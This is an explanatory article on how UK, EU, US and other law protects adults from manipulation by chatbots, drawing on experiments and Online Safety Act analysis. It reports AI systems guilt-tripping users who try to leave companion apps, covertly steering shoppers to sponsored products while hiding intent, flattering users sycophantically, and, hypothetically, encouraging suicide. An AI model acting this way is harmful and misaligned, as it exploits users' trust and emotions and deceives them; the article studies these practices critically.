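# Legal protection of adult users of conversational AI against manipulation

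## Manipulation, persuasion and the kinds of law that apply

Conversational AI is software that replies to people in ordinary language. General assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, draft text and help with plans. Companion chatbots are designed or used for an ongoing social, romantic or emotional relationship. Experiments have shown that both can change what adults believe and do. Sometimes they do this by manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. In the UK, the EU, the US, China and Australia, no single law covers all such manipulation. Adults have to look for protection in several bodies of law, many of which predate chatbots of this kind.

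Online-safety law mostly does not address the manipulation of adults by chatbots. In the UK, the regulator Ofcom explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* that services under the Online Safety Act must protect all users from illegal content, while the duties about other harmful content protect children. An adult whom a chatbot manipulates through content that is not illegal therefore has protection only if another law applies.

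### How many adults use chatbots, and for what

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published survey figures on 24 November 2026. Of 2,081 adults in Great Britain, 64% had recently used a chatbot, according to the Bangla-language news report *Teenagers Now Rely on AI Chatbots to Make Decisions, Survey Says* (bdnews24, 2026; title translated). Among children, 81% had used one in the previous six months, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

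Companionship is harder to measure. In *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom reports that both children and adults are turning to chatbots for it. Among children who use chatbots, 9% do so for company or someone to talk to. The nearest adult figures in bdnews24's report are that 12% had talked to AI-generated characters and 8% had used chatbots for mental health. The 12% is about one adult in eight if it refers to everyone in the survey, or about one in thirteen if it refers only to chatbot users. Talking to a character is also a rough proxy for companionship. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, notes that one child may enjoy a fictional conversation without any attachment, while another who seeks personal advice may not think of it as companionship. The same is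 surely true of adults.

Earlier in the year, Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reported that 54% of UK adults use AI tools. Of those users, 12% (about one UK adult in fifteen) used the tools for conversation, as did 19% of those aged 25 to 34. The 54% figure covers AI tools and the 64% figure covers chatbots, so the difference between them is not a clean measure of growth. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) gives higher figures, from a report by Florence Enock and Helen Margetts based on a survey of 2,000 adults. Among people who use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at least once a week, 31% use them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems or getting help with decisions, and a quarter have meaningful conversations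 with them at least occasionally. These figures are probably higher largely because they cover only weekly users, who are keener than adults in general, and count even occasional conversations.

On the lower counts, between one in fifteen and one in eight adults uses AI for conversation or talks to an AI character. In a country of about 55 million adults, that is roughly three and a half to seven million people. These figures don't measure how many people a chatbot has manipulated or harmed. But the Oxford figures suggest that a law confined to products marketed as companions would miss a good deal of emotional use, because people also discuss their troubles with the tools they use for drafting and searching.

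### Four forms of influence

Persuasion is the widest term and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by honest argument. If a woman tells a companion app that she is thinking of cancelling her subscription, and the app accurately lists the features she would lose, it is using honest persuasion, which philosophers call rational persuasion.

Suppose instead that the app tells her the refund period ended yesterday, when it runs for another week. This is deception, because she acts on a false belief that the app has given her. Coercion uses a threat instead of an argument and leaves her no acceptable choice. For example, the app might threaten to send her private messages to her employer unless she renews.

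Manipulation does not require a lie or a threat. For example, an app might stop asking a user to keep her subscription, then raise it again only after she has described a bad day, asking whether she really wants to lose the only one who listens to her. It may be true that no one else does. If the question works, it works because of its timing and her mood, and it gives her very little reason to keep paying. Manipulation and deception overlap, since a lie can also exploit someone's fears, and many cases of manipulation involve some deception.

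The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that manipulation is usually distinguished from both coercion and rational persuasion, but it describes the boundaries cautiously. Philosophers have no fully worked-out and well-supported theory of manipulation, and they may revise their view of particular tactics if they develop one. Guilt is a disputed case. Making someone feel guilty is perhaps not manipulative if they would prefer to do something seriously immoral. Whether a reproach counts as manipulation may therefore depend on whether the person has done anything to feel guilty about, which a user who logs off to go to bed has not.

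Some troubling influence consists entirely of true statements and decent arguments, which is a problem for a popular account of why manipulation is wrong. On that account, rational persuasion engages a person's capacity to reason and is morally harmless or even admirable, so manipulation must be wrong because it bypasses or subverts that capacity. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) describes a speaker who wants to convince a listener of something the speaker believes to be true and justifiable. The speaker deliberately leaves out an accurate piece of evidence, out of concern that it would mislead the listener by seeming to point the other way. For example, a doctor might recommend a safe treatment and leave out a statistic that patients tend to misread.

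People will disagree about whether the doctor manipulated the patient. They will disagree less about a salesperson who leaves out the same statistic to earn a commission, even though the patient would hear the same words. A transcript alone may therefore not show whether a chatbot is more like the doctor or the salesperson.

### Why the line is hard to draw for adults

Legal systems presume that adults can decide for themselves. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to assume that a person has the capacity to make a decision unless someone establishes that they lack it, and an unwise decision is not enough by itself to establish this. Consumer law in the UK and the EU similarly assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and careful, with special rules for vulnerable groups. An adult's bad choice is generally their own business, whereas adults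 have a reason to step in when a child makes one. An adult who complains of manipulation therefore has to overcome the presumption that they can decide for themselves, and much of the evidence concerns what went on in their own mind.

Intention to manipulate is harder to prove when a chatbot is involved. A judge can often infer a human manipulator's motive from what that person stood to gain. A chatbot's replies result from training, and its developer may have rewarded long conversations without ever deciding that the chatbot should make users feel guilty for leaving. Nobody may then be liable under a rule that requires intention.

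Harm can also build up over a conversation, so a regulator who checks messages one by one could approve every message and still miss it. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy*, considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, including the way an interaction develops over time.

Legislators have mostly tied liability to facts that are easier to establish than manipulation, such as a false statement, a purchase, words that amount to a crime, or the user being a child. There is a good argument for this restraint, because a general ban on exploiting emotion would reach charity appeals, sermons and most election campaigns, and would leave officials to decide which influences on adults are legitimate. The counterargument is that the presumption of competence developed around dealings between people, in which an adult can usually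 tell that someone is selling something and can walk away. A chatbot may hold months of a user's confidences and adjust each reply to them, and the user may not know that anyone is selling anything. The case for restraint seems stronger against a broad ban than against narrow rules about particular techniques, such as making users feel guilty when they try to leave.

### The kinds of law at work

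Online-safety law regulates the companies that run online services. According to Ofcom, the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is, or forms part of, one of the types of service defined in the Act. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers a standalone chatbot, which talks only to its user, answers from its own model without searching the web, and does not let users share its output on the service. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Australia has a comparable regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Ofcom does not award compensation to victims, and a user who complains to it can hope at most that the service will change.

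Consumer law controls commercial practices, meaning conduct by a business connected with promoting or supplying products to consumers. It forbids businesses to mislead consumers or pressure them unfairly. The main enforcers are the Competition and Markets Authority in the UK, national consumer authorities in EU countries, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in the US. A consumer in the EU may be able to claim compensation, a lower price or release from the contract, whereas an American consumer cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act and has to rely on state law or wait for the agency to obtain refunds. Most consumer-law tests depend on a transactional decision, which is a consumer's decision about buying, paying for, keeping or using rights over a product. If a chatbot changes only what someone believes or feels, there may be no such decision.

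AI-specific law applies because of the technology, whether or not anyone buys anything. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems, several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and China has rules for AI that imitates human interaction. Public authorities do most of the enforcing: national market surveillance authorities in the EU, attorneys general in the American states, and the Cyberspace Administration in China. The AI Act lets individuals complain to an authority but does not itself give them a right to compensation. California's companion chatbot law, by contrast, lets users injured by a violation sue for damages.

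Victims enforce civil liability themselves, by suing. A user, or the family of a user who has died, may claim that the company was negligent or that the chatbot was a defective product. Under contract law, English courts can also undo a transaction for undue influence, which here means the abuse of a relationship of trust. (In consumer law, the same phrase means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer.) A successful claimant can get money or get out of the bargain, and civil liability is the only one of the four bodies of law whose main purpose is to compensate the victim. But the claimant ordinarily has to prove that the chatbot caused a loss that courts recognise, and has to fund a lawsuit against a large company.

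### Five test situations

Five hypothetical situations allow a comparison of these laws on the same facts. In each one, the only participants in the conversation are the AI and an adult user with full legal capacity.

- Goodbye: A user pays a monthly fee for a companion app. When the user says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely and that leaving now is unkind, and the user stays for another hour. The user has lost some sleep and bought nothing new. Whether the exchange helped to keep the subscription going is a further question, and under consumer law it may be the decisive one.

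- Shopping: A user asks an assistant which mattress to buy. The assistant steers the user towards one whose seller pays the assistant's provider, and does not mention the payment. The mattress may be perfectly good and every statement about it true, so the complaint rests on what the assistant left out. The loss to any one buyer is probably small.

- Suicide: A user in despair tells an assistant about thoughts of suicide, and the assistant encourages the user to die. This is the gravest of the five and the least ambiguous morally. A human being who intentionally did the same in England would commit a crime. A chatbot is not a person whom a court can convict, which makes it less clear how the criminal law, and the safety duties that depend on it, apply to its words.

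- Delusion: Over several weeks an assistant confirms a user's false beliefs, for example that neighbours are spying on the user or that the user has made a discovery which governments want to suppress. Any single reply might pass for politeness. The harm builds up gradually, the user buys nothing on the strength of it, and the company can argue that the user was already ill.

- Politics: Before an election, an assistant shifts a user's vote with inaccurate claims about a candidate. No one need have intended the inaccuracy. The user has spent no money and suffered no injury of the kind for which courts usually award damages. Much of the harm, if there is any, falls on other people: manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends, as Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* puts it, and a voter who never learns that the claims were wrong has no reason to complain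 to anyone.

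## What experiments show about AI influence on adults

### Political persuasion

The largest experiments on AI influence concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average model moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

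Tailoring an AI's arguments to each listener added less than half a point to their effect. Instructions and training mattered more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A law that covered only the biggest developers would therefore miss some persuasive models.

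The models' claims were mostly accurate (81%), but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The voter in the politics situation might therefore prove that the assistant made false claims and that their opinion changed, but still be unable to prove that the false claims changed it.

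Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including four world champion debaters, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The elite debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, so its advantage probably comes from the number of claims it can make. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt lied to. Regulators who rely on complaints may therefore hear about few of the false claims.

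AI also changes what people do, not just how they answer on a rating scale. In the same project, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the signing rate for real petitions by 19.7 percentage points.

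Much of this may be honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing manipulation itself. The Google DeepMind researchers studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, or to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they had not. Yet the two sets of instructions changed people's views on policy about equally, and appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. Counting manipulative tactics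 in a transcript therefore measures a chatbot's behaviour but is a poor guide to its effect on the user.

### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular companion apps and found that five put pressure on users who tried to leave. Another AI model played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across those five apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, a tempting hook, a refusal to let go or a similar tactic, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used these tactics, which would help a claimant who argues that a safer design was available.

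To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. After a plea ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"), they stayed for 42 seconds. They stayed longest, 98 seconds, when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and they sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.2 after the neutral reply.

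People who stayed often still wanted to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after the pressure, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were just being polite. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra engagement.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The plea raised the average from 46 to 70 out of 100. With the "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, the average was 43, no different from a neutral goodbye.

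In the hypothetical goodbye situation, the user stays an extra hour. The participants in these experiments stayed about a minute longer, could not have stayed more than ten minutes, and were not paying for a subscription. The experiments are good evidence that pressure delays leaving, but they do not show that it keeps people subscribed, which would matter more under consumer law. The reaction to the plea suggests that guilt might even drive paying customers away.

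### Flattery and emotional dependence

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose study in *Science* had 2,405 participants, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In an experiment reported in the earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either readily took their side or did not. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also trusted their model more and were keener to use it again.

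*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that consulting a chatbot brought people with opposing leanings closer together, even though the chatbot favoured arguments for whatever each user already preferred. In the experiment, 1,500 people received a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, and said which way they were leaning before some of them consulted the chatbot. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who consulted it than among those who did not, a modest difference. A deliberately more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still did not drive people apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had predicted that AI advice would widen the gap.

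The results are compatible, partly because the studies used different tasks and made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison was with no chatbot at all. A chatbot can be better than no advice and still be worse than it could be. The comparison between two chatbots seems more relevant to a lawsuit over a defective design, where the claimant may have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. But neither study was about people with delusions, so applying the results to them requires extrapolation.

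Emotional dependence takes longer to study. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity directly so that it acted warm and sought a relationship with some participants, and acted cool and formal with others. Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment to the warm versions grew, however. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with them than with the cool versions and increased faster over the month, and people who had used them were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the warm and cool groups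 did not differ measurably in emotional or social health.

The trial supports a complaint that a design feature makes people want more of a product without making them better off, but not a claim that warmth made the average user ill.

### Hidden commercial steering

The most direct experimental evidence is about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a large catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". These titles were chosen at random, so on average they were no better than the rest.

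When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot only showed sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%, and fewer than a quarter of those users reported noticing any bias. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the figure to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of users reported noticing any bias.

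Loss is harder to establish. People whom the chatbot had steered kept their book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar in its place. Once they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. A regulator could use this study to argue that hidden steering changes what consumers choose, but it would be much less useful to an individual buyer seeking damages.

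### Whether disclosure helps

Many chatbot laws rely on telling people that they are talking to AI. The EU's AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026, unless it is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. In their experiment, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them.

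| What participants saw | Average shift in opinion (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The AI label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, already knew they were talking to AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which authorship labels on written messages also had no significant effect on how much the messages changed people's views, even though nearly everyone believed the label they saw.

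Disclosing the aim worked much better, although about half of the effect remained. That disclosure was unusually explicit because it quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal. An ordinary advertising label may be too weak. When Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, down from 61.2%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

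These results are evidence against relying on an AI label alone to protect users from influence, though a label may still help people who are unsure what they are talking to. The results also weaken the defence that the user knew it was a machine, since nearly all the participants knew this and the chatbot still influenced them. Disclosure of aims is more promising, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that its effect may fade as people get used to it and depends on companies reporting their aims truthfully. It is also unclear what a company would disclose if its companion app made users feel guilty without being instructed to.

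### Lasting effects, individual harm and intent

Most of these experiments measured the effect on people minutes after a conversation. In the 2025 political study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o. In the contest with expert persuaders, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

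How much the duration of an effect matters depends on the legal claim. A short-lived effect is enough to produce a purchase, or a vote if the conversation is close to polling day. Someone who claims a lasting psychological injury needs evidence that covers months or years, and four weeks of data from Kirk and colleagues' trial are not enough. However, most of the persuasion experiments tested one or two conversations, and people who talk to a chatbot every day may respond differently.

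An average effect is also weak evidence about any one person. Kirk and colleagues found that some people wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that might signal dependence. They estimated that one additional person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a warm AI instead of a cool one, or for every 11 if the warm AI also discussed personal and emotional matters. But 23% of all participants showed the pattern. These figures suggest that warmth accounts for roughly one in six cases among users of the warm AI, and one in three in the second comparison. Civil courts in England and the US generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. A claimant with only these statistics would probably lose, so they would need personal evidence such as chat logs, medical records and the order of events. Regulators are better placed because they can often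 act on the likely effect on consumers in general.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm, so their experiments use small stakes, whereas the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm. Evidence about the gravest harms, such as suicide and delusion, has to come mainly from records of actual cases.

Intent is the hardest thing to prove from outside a company. In laboratory experiments, researchers know what the chatbot was supposed to do because they wrote its instructions. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues shows how companion apps replied when users said goodbye, but not why. A company may have told its app to make users feel guilty, or the model may have learned from human writing how people plead. In the Google DeepMind study, a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate was still manipulative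 in 8.8% of its replies.

The company holds most of the evidence that could settle the question: the chatbot's instructions, the behaviour that training rewarded, and any internal tests. A company that ran its own goodbye experiment, saw the result and kept the messages would find it hard to deny knowing their effect. A law that depends on such knowledge therefore gives companies a reason not to test, unless it also requires testing.

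## The UK Online Safety Act: which chatbots it covers and what it requires

Ofcom can compel a company to disclose how a service works, which would make it much easier to prove what a chatbot was designed to do. But Ofcom has this power only for its work under the Online Safety Act, which doesn't cover all chatbots. Coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, such as search the web, rather than on how dangerous it is.

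### The scope test

The Online Safety Act 2023 can cover a chatbot in three ways. The chatbot may be, or form part of, a user-to-user service, which section 3 defines as an internet service on which users may encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. It may be a search service, which lets people search more than one website or database. Or it may publish pornographic images, video or audio.

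A standalone chatbot meets neither of the first two definitions, so under the test in Ofcom's December 2025 explainer it is outside the Act unless it can generate pornography. If it can, the provider's main duty is to keep children out with effective age checks, which do not protect adults from manipulation by the chatbot. The law firm Katten reports in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) that in January 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Novi Ltd met the age-check duty for its generative AI service, Joi.com.

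A social network with a built-in chatbot is easier to bring within the Act. X, for example, is a user-to-user service because its users see each other's posts, and they can summon the chatbot Grok in public threads. According to Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), AI-generated content that users share on such a service counts as user-generated content and is regulated like a post that a human wrote. According to the same letter, the Act also covers group chats in which several people talk to a chatbot together.

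Ofcom (2026) explained in a statement about Grok that, even on a covered service, the illegal-content and children's duties apply to AI output only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. The duties therefore do not apply to what a chatbot generates in a one-to-one exchange without searching or sharing, which is where most of the manipulation that researchers have studied happens.

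It is also somewhat unclear how the Act treats public posts by a company's own bot. The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that user-generated content includes content a user produces with an automated tool, but not the output of accounts the provider controls. It could therefore matter a good deal whether a public reply from Grok belongs to the user who asked for it or to the company that runs Grok.

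An assistant that searches the web is a search service. Ofcom's letter gives the example of a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, which lists the large services that have extra duties, includes ChatGPT's search function alongside Google Search and Bing. But a footnote limits the entry to search content, without finding that OpenAI owes the extra duties for ChatGPT's other output. If a user describes a failing marriage and ChatGPT searches for local counsellors, the Act may therefore apply to that answer but not to a later one that ChatGPT writes without searching.

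Lawyers disagree about how much of even the first answer counts. Cody Rei-Anderson, a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act covers at most what the chatbot finds through its search. The Act may not cover even that, because it refers to a search request made by the user, and here the chatbot searches on the user's behalf. Winston Taylor takes the broader view that search results need not be copies of other people's content, so an AI-written summary could qualify. This view fits better with Ofcom's decision to register ChatGPT Search, although Winston Taylor also asks whether a chatbot that relies on another company's search engine controls enough of the search to be a search service.

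Ofcom's 2024 letter treats platforms such as Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to, as user-to-user services, and everything the characters write as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson accepts that these platforms are user-to-user services but questions whether everything the characters write is user-generated content, because the Act's definition requires that another user may encounter the content, and nobody else can normally read a private chat with a character. Ofcom's 2026 statement about one-to-one exchanges seems closer to Rei-Anderson's view than to the letter. Winston Taylor concludes that Replika, a companion app whose users never encounter one another's content, is probably not a user-to-user service.

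| Type of chatbot | Does the Act cover the service? | Which output do the illegal-content duties reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a social network (Grok on X) | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | Output that users share with each other; generally not private chats |
| Assistant that searches the web (ChatGPT) | Yes, as a search service | Search results, and perhaps summaries of them |
| Platform for user-made characters (Character.AI) | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Disputed: everything the characters write, or only what other users can see |
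| Companion that talks only to its user and does not search (Replika, on Winston Taylor's analysis) | No, unless it can generate pornography | None |

### The duties of covered services

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes two sets of duties for user-to-user services. Search services have similar duties. To protect all users, the provider of a user-to-user service must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on it. The provider must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, meaning content that amounts to a priority offence, and swiftly take such content down once it knows about it. It must also reduce the risk that people use the service to commit priority offences, and give users an easy way to report illegal content. These duties took effect in March 2025.

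The children's duties followed in July 2025 and cover much more, because they also apply to lawful content. John Woodhouse's briefing for the House of Commons Library, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), gives the examples of bullying, depictions of serious violence, and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If a covered service shows a 17-year-old a message that presents suicide as a reasonable choice, the children's duties can apply even if the message is lawful, whereas for an 18-year-old the Act requires the service to act only if the message is criminal.

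There is a dispute over how hard a service must look for illegal content. In November 2026 Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft law, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in its session *The Online Safety Act* (2026), that Ofcom interprets the duties too narrowly. He said Ofcom denies that platforms must search proactively for illegal content, even though the Act requires them to prevent access to it. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told the same session that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, noted that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as taking content down. All three helped to make the law, so they have some stake in the view that its text is sound.

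The argument matters more for chatbots than for social media. Taking down a post protects everyone who has not yet seen it, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who has already read it, so only prevention would protect that person. Winston Taylor also thinks takedown and complaints systems are almost certainly not enough for chatbots.

If a service persistently breaks the rules, Ofcom can fine it and can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from it, or internet providers to block it. The court must be satisfied that the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom does not expect to seek such orders routinely.

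### When a chatbot's words are illegal content

Content is illegal under section 59 of the Online Safety Act 2023 if it amounts to a relevant offence. A relevant offence is either a priority offence, listed in the Act's schedules, or another statutory offence whose victim or intended victim is an individual.

Parliament left some crimes out of the wider group, including offences about the quality of goods and about unqualified people performing services, which might otherwise have been useful against a chatbot that poses as a doctor. The most important omission for manipulation is the unfair-trading offences in consumer law, which cover misleading and aggressive selling. Section 59 originally referred to regulations of 2008, and HSF Kramer's *What is illegal content and what are the key duties* (2024) identifies the current offences as those in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers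 Act 2024. Parliament presumably wanted to leave these offences to consumer regulators, but as a result Ofcom cannot rely on the crimes closest to commercial manipulation.

Most of the remaining offences require a guilty state of mind, which the criminal law does not recognise a chatbot as having. Under section 59(12), a bot's content can still amount to an offence. Section 192 requires a provider to treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. For a bot, the provider must consider the state of mind of the person it may assume controls the bot, or of the person who actually controls it if the provider knows who that is.

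Winston Taylor writes that the Act does not expressly settle whether a chatbot's actions can be attributed to its provider or its user. Section 192(7) seems to partly answer this by pointing to whoever controls the bot, but it does not define control. A user-made character could be controlled, for example, by the company that trained the model, the user who wrote the character's instructions, or even the person chatting with it, whose messages steer the replies.

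The rule works well when a person uses a chatbot to commit a crime. For example, a fraudster might run AI-written profiles on a dating app to win people's affection and then ask them for money. The dating app is a user-to-user service, the messages are user-generated content, and the app can readily infer that whoever controls the profiles is acting dishonestly. The Act therefore protects adults whom a chatbot manipulates in this way.

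Section 192 works badly when the chatbot belongs to the service, because Parliament wrote it for platforms that have to judge other people's posts. A company that applies it to its own chatbot has to ask whether it has reasonable grounds to infer that the company itself had a criminal intention. It will almost always answer no, usually with good reason. It would be bold to argue that a company intended a particular harmful reply because it knew that some would occur, although English courts allow a jury to find intention where a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, and a company with millions of users may know that its chatbot will sometimes encourage someone to die.

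### Offences that could reach manipulation

Several offences overlap with manipulation, but each has an element that a chatbot acting without human direction is unlikely to satisfy.

- Encouraging or assisting suicide is a priority offence. Nobody has to die or attempt suicide for someone to commit it, but the person must intend to encourage or assist.

- Encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, an offence which the Online Safety Act itself created, has a similar requirement of intention. It has since become a priority offence, and in June 2026 Ofcom published draft measures on it for user-to-user services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft amended Illegal Content Codes of Practice* (2026).

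- Fraud requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. It can consist of a false or misleading statement, or of abusing a position in which someone is expected to protect another person's financial interests. The second form might suit a trusted AI adviser, but only if a court accepted that the company behind it held such a position.

- Foreign interference covers certain conduct, including misrepresentation, by which someone seeks to interfere with matters such as how people vote. There must be a link to a foreign power, so it does not cover a chatbot that simply gets the facts wrong.

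- Controlling or coercive behaviour sounds like a good description of a possessive companion app. But the offence applies only between people who are personally connected, such as partners or relatives, and a chatbot is not a person.

- Sending a false communication is an offence if the sender knows the information is false and intends it to cause real psychological or physical harm. It is not a priority offence, and a model that merely agrees with a user's mistaken beliefs gives little sign of either state of mind in its developer.

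In practice, the Act protects adults far better from people who use chatbots to commit crimes than from chatbots that harm their own users. Those priorities were reasonable for a law about social media, where the danger usually comes from another person.

### Why Parliament dropped the duties to protect adults

An earlier version of the law, the UK government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), would have gone further in protecting adults. Its definition of content harmful to adults covered lawful content that carried a material risk of significant physical or psychological harm to an adult of ordinary sensibilities. The largest user-to-user services would have had to assess such risks, state in their terms of service how they would deal with the content, and apply those terms consistently, but they would not have had to remove it. This became known as the "legal but harmful" part of the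 Bill.

In November 2022 the culture secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that the government would drop these duties for adults and keep the protections for children. Supporters of the change argued that the state should not single out online speech for disapproval when adults could lawfully say the same thing offline. They also feared that companies facing enormous fines would delete anything doubtful, even if the Bill did not require it, and that a test of psychological harm was too vague to restrain them. Even with the duties removed, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch complains in *Five things you need to know about the Online Safety Act* that a debate about protecting children ended in a law that regulates everyone's speech.

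Opponents of the change replied that the duties banned nothing and mostly required platforms to be honest about their own rules. Samaritans, the suicide-prevention charity, argued that suicide and self-harm content continues to harm people after they turn 18. Critics also objected that the government's alternative, which gave adults tools to filter what they saw, put the work on the people at risk, who may be the least likely to look for a safety setting when they are in crisis.

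Vagueness was the best reason for removal, since almost any upsetting political argument might harm somebody. The censorship claim was weaker because it depended on how companies would react, not on what the Bill ordered them to do. It is also less persuasive against rules for chatbots. A law that stopped a companion app from pleading with users who want to leave would not silence any member of the public, although adults do have an interest in asking chatbots about disturbing or unpopular subjects.

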